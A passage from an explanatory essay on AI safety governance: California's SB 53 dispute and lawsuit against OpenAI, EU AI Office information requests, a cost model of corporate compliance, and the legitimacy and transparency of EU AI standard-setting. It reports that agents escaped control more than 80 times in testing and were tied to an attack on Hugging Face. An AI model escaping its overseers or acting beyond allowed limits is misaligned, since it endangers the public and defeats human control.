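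OpenAI denies breaking the law. It assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the basis of its approach, and says the newer document explains how its practices fit legal requirements. But the older Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control, so this reply doesn't fully answer the complaint. A court would also need to know whether OpenAI had promised to publish the levels or only to assign them, in which case an internal record might be enough. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had committed to publishing its risk assessments.

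California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is not known to have brought a case under SB 53. He sued OpenAI on other grounds on 16 November, over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law and another for public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and endangered the public. He says the company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

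OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, while the company says it has engaged constructively (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court is known to have ruled on the claims.

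Bonta's suit could make misleading safety claims costly even when they appear outside a framework. He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, but courts can also count each misleading statement as a violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

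### The European Commission's first requests

The Commission used its new powers over general-purpose models within a month. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests:

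- Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, independent testing and monitoring after release.
- More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules and provide summaries of their training data. They had not published detailed summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. If its answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it is building secure facilities to run its own tests, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission still depended on companies to offer access. OpenAI had offered it a cybersecurity model,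 but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not produced access to Claude Mythos Preview.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission had not named the companies, and a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. It is not known to have announced any such finding, or any fine, since then.

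### When companies are likely to comply

Four conditions for compliance emerge from this record:

1. **A precise duty.** OpenAI and the Midas Project could dispute the February release because the framework was ambiguous. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to make SB 53 more explicit about monitoring models during training and testing, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*.
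2. **Conduct that others can observe.** The Midas Project noticed the missing risk levels because system cards are public. By contrast, AI companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.
3. **A cost for breach.** Nobody penalised the six Seoul signatories that had published no framework by the end of 2025. Responsible Care's members in the 1990s had as little to fear, unlike INPO's.
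4. **An affordable cost of obeying.** All sixteen companies in Wang and colleagues' study reported what their models could do, which is cheap and helps to sell them. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because it might have been unable to meet the highest security requirements alone.

The conditions can partly make up for one another. If *C* is the net cost of obeying, *p* the chance that someone detects and proves a breach, and *L* what the company would then lose, a company that cares only about money complies when

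*C* < *p* × *L*.

A vague duty lowers *p*, because a breach is harder to prove. If a company gains at least as much from complying as it spends, *C* is zero or less and no penalty is needed. Companies also have employees who care about safety, so some companies will comply even when the formula predicts they won't.

The formula gives very different results for publishing a safety report and protecting model weights:

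| Condition | Publishing a safety report | Protecting model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Precise duty | Easy to write: a deadline and a list of contents | Hard, because adequate security depends on who is attacking |
| Observable conduct | Anyone can see that a report is missing, but not whether it is accurate | Outsiders see little unless a theft comes to light |
| Cost for breach | Criticism, and a fine where the law requires a report | Loss of a valuable asset if thieves succeed, but rarely a penalty before then |
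| Cost of obeying | Staff time and perhaps a short delay | High and continuing, and perhaps beyond any company's means against the most capable state hackers |

If a report costs $500,000 and someone is certain to notice and prove its absence, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is enough to deter a company from skipping it. But if adequate security for model weights costs $50 million a year more than the company would spend to protect its own business, and outsiders have a 2% chance of proving a lapse, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 billion. If confidential inspections raised that chance to 50%, a penalty just above $100 million would be enough.

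These figures are invented, but if the real ones are at all similar, a regulator would gain more from inspecting security than from raising fines alone. An inspector could publish whether a company had met a stated level of protection and keep the details secret. Developers with good security could then prove it without helping thieves, and those with no evidence of it could no longer use secrecy as an excuse.

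## What makes a code legitimate

A company that cared only about money would obey a rule whenever obeying cost less than the likely penalty. People also obey because they accept that whoever made the rule had the right to make it. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), a study of 1,575 Chicago residents, the psychologist Tom Tyler found that people who regarded the police and courts as legitimate broke the law less, and that legitimacy mattered more than how likely they thought they were to get caught. Executives may be more calculating than the people Tyler studied, but legitimacy still matters in AI safety because much of the evidence is inside the companies. A developer that accepts an inspector's authority is more likely to report bad news that the inspector would never have found.

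A rule-maker has legitimacy when the people its rules bind and affect accept its right to set them. Legitimacy differs from legality, popularity and effectiveness. A parliament can lawfully hand rule-making to a private committee that few citizens would trust with it. People can hate a tax and still accept that parliament may levy it. A chip maker could force every AI developer to follow its safety rules by refusing to supply any that didn't, but even if the rules worked very well, few people would accept that a supplier had the right to make them.

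### Why people accept a rule-maker

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Legitimacy is pragmatic when people accept an organization because it serves their interests, moral when they think it does the right thing, and cognitive when they take it for granted. A small developer might support a safety code because a certificate wins customers, and a parent might support it because manipulating children is wrong. Twenty years after the code is adopted, an engineer might run the tests it requires because nobody remembers releasing a model without them.

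Political scientists more often divide legitimacy by where it comes from. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input (who takes part in making the rules) from output (what the rules achieve). In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" (how fairly, openly and competently the rule-makers work in between). Suchman mainly explains why people accept a body, while Scharpf and Schmidt give reasons they should.

### The charge of capture

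Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, accuses "industry-dominated forums" of writing Europe's AI standards behind closed doors. The charge of capture runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies hold most of the expertise that a technical standard needs.
2. Their employees and consultants therefore fill the committees.
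3. The committees therefore write rules that suit the companies.
4. Rules that suit the companies they bind have no claim to anyone else's acceptance.

The claim about expertise is mostly true of frontier models, since few people outside the developers have trained one. It is less true of the high-risk systems that the European standards cover. The European Ombudsman noted in September 2025 that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, used fairness in language models as their test case, and pointed out that no universal formula makes a model fair and that discrimination laws differ between countries. A statistician can measure how often a hiring tool rejects older applicants, but has no special authority to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

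The membership of JTC 21, the committee that drafts the European standards, is hard to establish. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, 55% in all, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM, while 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission (2025) replied that the committee had more than 200 experts, but agreed that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of technical standards.

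In February 2026, however, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire from March 2025. Both counts could be right, because Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as industry, whereas a self-employed consultant might tick "independent" on a questionnaire. Moving all 24 consultants out of the industry group would cut its share of the original 143 from 55% to 38%. Industry's share therefore depends partly on who the consultants' clients are, which outsiders can't find out. The committee's online platform shows only which national organisation appointed each expert, and its code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

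Even 38% would exceed the one-third limit that ANSI usually sets for a single interest on a committee that writes safety standards. But national organisations, not companies, vote on the European texts. ETSI, a third European standards body, lets companies vote directly, so since 2022 EU law has required it to let national standards organisations make the decisions on standards that the Commission requests.

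There is much less evidence that the rules suit the companies. Companies also want different things. For example, a small firm that builds on a large developer's model benefits when the developer has to document it properly. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group that developed EN 18286, the quality management standard. Firms that already held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates presumably wanted the Commission to accept that standard for the same purpose, but the Commission refused. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft, but none of them write the text.

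To prove capture, a critic would need to show that a clause became weaker after a company objected to it. The minutes and working documents that might show this are confidential, so the claim of capture remains unproven. That offers little reassurance to people who have to rely on the standards.

The consumer organisation ANEC is the best example of what a group from outside industry can do. It has experts in all of the committee's working groups, and CEN-CENELEC credits it with contributing to EN 18286 "from the beginning", though the announcement doesn't identify any clause that ANEC changed. ANEC has no vote. It receives an average of €1.37 million a year in EU grants for its standards work on all products, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process. ECOS, which represents environmental interests, appears mostly to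 watch the AI work without joining in.

The last premise, about authority, is too strong. British doctors dominated the General Medical Council, which regulates them, for well over a century, and the public largely accepted it. That acceptance weakened after a series of scandals, and since 2009 half of the council's members have been lay people. Rules can also both suit companies and protect the public, as rules on guarding model weights probably would. The Commission, rather than the standards committee, decides whether a standard gains legal effect, so European standards get some of their authority from a public body. Outsiders still have to trust that the drafting was fair.

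### Rules written without the experts

Defenders of industry's role usually argue that rules written without practitioners fail in practice. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical people, and that private companies are the main users of those specifications. European history offers some support. Before 1985, lawmakers tried to write technical details into directives, and some directives took a decade or more, by which time the technology had moved on. The drafters of the EU's code for general-purpose AI also dropped a rule on safety reports after respondents warned that it could discourage staff from researching risks.

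This is a good argument for asking companies what would work, but it doesn't show that they need a majority or that the public shouldn't know who they are. Drafters can hear from practitioners without giving them control of the text, as the independent chairs of the EU's code did. Even so, campaigners alleged that consultancies supporting the drafting had conflicts of interest, according to Euronews (2025).

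Rushing a standard can make the process less fair. When CEN and CENELEC let delayed AI standards skip the final vote, they also gave the most delayed drafts to small groups of experts. A small group works faster, but it is easier to dominate, and an organisation like ANEC may not have a seat. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* reports that the leaders of several AI standards projects asked for the consensus-building process to be restored, probably in response to these measures. Their objection is credible because they were running the projects and had good reason to want them finished.

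### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies sell their standards, and the income helps pay for the committees. This seems reasonable while a standard is only advice, but once a law relies on it, a rejected job applicant may have to buy the standard to find out what the maker of a hiring tool should have checked. Companies have to pay too, and Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* points out that doing without the standard is often costly as well.

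Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org from the United States and Right to Know from Ireland, challenged this practice. In 2018 they asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on testing for nickel. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

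In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (C-588/21 P), decided on 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. Its reasoning had three steps:

1. Harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, as the Court had held in *James Elliott*.
2. The rule of law requires free access to EU law, so that people can find out their rights and duties and check whether others are meeting theirs.
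3. This created what Euronews (2024) quotes as an "overriding public interest" in disclosure, which outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests.

The judgment gives people a right to request these standards from the Commission. The Court didn't decide whether copyright can protect them, and it didn't order standards bodies to stop selling copies. An American appeals court had reached a similar result on different grounds in 2023, in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*. It found that the same non-profit could post standards online for free when American law had incorporated them, because this was fair use.

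The Commission accepts that it has to disclose harmonised standards, but only after it has cited them in the Official Journal. It has now cited EN 18286, so the public should be able to get that standard from the Commission for free. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a cited harmonised standard and remains for sale. ISO and IEC, whose texts many European standards adopt, sued the Commission in December 2024 over its release of standards based on their work. They have reason to worry about lost revenue. If sales fall and standards bodies charge more to take part, large companies will pay and consumer groups will drop out. Public funding could prevent that, but governments would have to agree to provide it.

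### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Free access to a finished standard doesn't help anyone influence it. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was failing to make the drafting open and accountable. It wanted the Commission to:

- publish the affiliations of the experts;
- make consultants declare their interests and clients;
- publish minutes and working documents;
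- improve the balance of interests on the committee.

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to its *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025). The Commission replied that a standard is not part of EU law until the Commission cites it, so the public interest in free access to law doesn't extend to drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially, and that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

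The Commission's argument is incomplete because the Court wasn't asked about the drafting of standards. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, but that doesn't show there is no such interest in disclosing how they are drafted. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, made this point in her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Openness during drafting might be justified for different reasons, since people read a finished law to learn their duties but read minutes to see who shaped the law.

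On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent. She can't compel the Commission to comply, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. But the Commission has some leverage over them. Its request for AI standards already requires them to report every six months on how well they have included different groups, so a future request could perhaps require a public list of affiliations too.

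The Ombudsman's request supports the complaint about secrecy, but it is not evidence that companies weakened a standard. A list of affiliations wouldn't prove that either, although it would show whether industry has 38% or 55% of the seats.

### Are common rules a moat?

Smaller companies worry that the leaders will use common rules to keep them out. When FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objected to an antitrust waiver for AI companies, he warned that their request could be seen as "moat digging", according to Fladgate. In business, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors.

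Rules can have this effect because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $600,000 outside audit would take 6% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million a year, but only about 0.001% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion. The leaders may also pay nothing extra to follow a rule based on what they already do.

A rule can favour the largest companies even when nobody intended it to. The EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018 and wasn't written by Google or Facebook, provides some evidence of this. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors, and the supplier market was 17% more concentrated, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of these changes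 faded by the end of the year, though they persisted in advertising.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). He has argued that AI companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. That argument is plausible for harms to a developer's own customers but much weaker for harms to everyone else, as the chemical industry's record suggests.

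Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have a more specific objection. A code that requires a company to monitor how customers use a model, or to withdraw it after an incident, assumes that the company still controls it. An open-weight developer can't meet either requirement. In October 2023, people from Meta and Hugging Face were among those who signed a joint statement organised by Mozilla. The statement argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that hasty regulation can concentrate power. But being unable to recall a model is also a real difference in risk, and a rule that treats open models more strictly for that reason isn't necessarily a way to protect established companies from competition.

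The companies that back common rules deny that they want a cartel and say they want a referee. Amodei prefers a government agency to an industry body, OpenAI's Chris Lehane has called on the US government to set formal safety standards and create a regulator, and Hassabis offered open-source developers a place on his proposed board. These companies can also point out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The $600,000 audit would cost the smallest company that the law fully covers about 0.1% of its $500 million revenue.

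These offers reduce the problem but don't remove it. The planned Standards Authority doesn't expect to evaluate Meta and many open-source developers at first, so they will probably avoid its early costs. But by the time the rules apply to them, their competitors may have already decided what the tests are. The leaders' motives matter less than what the rules require. A requirement looks like a barrier to competition if its cost is unrelated to the danger of the model, or if a smaller company can't meet it with a different but equally safe method.

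### Rules from other countries

Frontier AI poses risks to people everywhere, but most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Formal standards bodies are more inclusive than the groups these companies form themselves. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees credited the main international bodies with broad representation and strong reputations, though they also reported problems with participation. On ISO's AI committee, Rwanda's vote counts as much as the United States'. But a vote gives a country little influence without people who can spend years in working groups, and American technology companies can afford far more of them. Some countries are only "correspondent members" of ISO, which may adopt its standards nationally but generally can't vote on them.

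Countries follow such standards for several reasons. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards. An exporter may need to meet a foreign standard whatever its own government thinks. A small country that adopts an existing standard saves the cost of writing its own and may get a better one than it could have written.

In Scharpf's terms, these countries accept weak input in exchange for good output. This is fair enough for a common vocabulary or a file format. It is harder to defend for a standard on discrimination, or on how much catastrophic risk is tolerable, since there is no reason to expect Kenya and the United States to agree. The trade rules have broad exceptions for standards that don't suit a country's legitimate aims, but a government needs some expertise to argue that an exception applies.

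Roberts and Ziosi recommend that traditional standards bodies handle well-established issues and work with faster, newer institutions on the newest technical issues. This division makes sense for speed, but the newest and most consequential tests would come from places like the Frontier Model Forum or government AI institutes, where most countries are not represented. Letting a body with wider membership decide how much risk is acceptable, while the specialists design the tests, would reduce this problem.

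### A secret code that works and an open one that doesn't

In a hypothetical example, three developers write a Closed Code in six weeks without inviting anyone else, and they publish neither the text nor the minutes. Over the next two years, serious safety incidents at their companies fall by half. Forty other countries spend five years on an Open Code. They pay civil society groups to attend, answer every comment and publish the text for free. They end up asking developers to "consider" severe risks, and no company changes anything.

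| Basis of legitimacy | Closed Code | Open Code |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic: it serves my interest | Strong for the three companies and the people it protects, weak for rivals | Weak for the public, though companies may like a code that costs them nothing |
| Moral: it is right | Good results, bad procedure | Good procedure, bad results |
| Cognitive: people take it for granted | Possible once the tests become routine | Also possible, since people can get used to an empty ritual |
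| Input: who takes part | Fails | Passes |
| Throughput: how fairly it is done | Fails | Passes |
| Output: what it achieves | Passes | Fails |

Suchman's theory predicts that different audiences will accept different codes, because people judge both procedures and results when they ask whether something is right. Scharpf's division doesn't favor one code either, since each has what the other lacks. Schmidt, however, argues that good procedure can't make up for poor results, while corrupt or secretive procedure can discredit even good ones. On her view, the Open Code isn't legitimate enough to rely on, and the Closed Code could lose its legitimacy as soon as outsiders begin to doubt it.

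If incidents really fell by half, the Closed Code is better in the short run because people are safer under it. But the three developers count their own incidents, and without access to the text or the records, nobody else can tell whether the models became safer or the staff stopped reporting. Because the case for the Closed Code rests entirely on its results, the developers would have to open at least their records before anyone had good reason to believe them.
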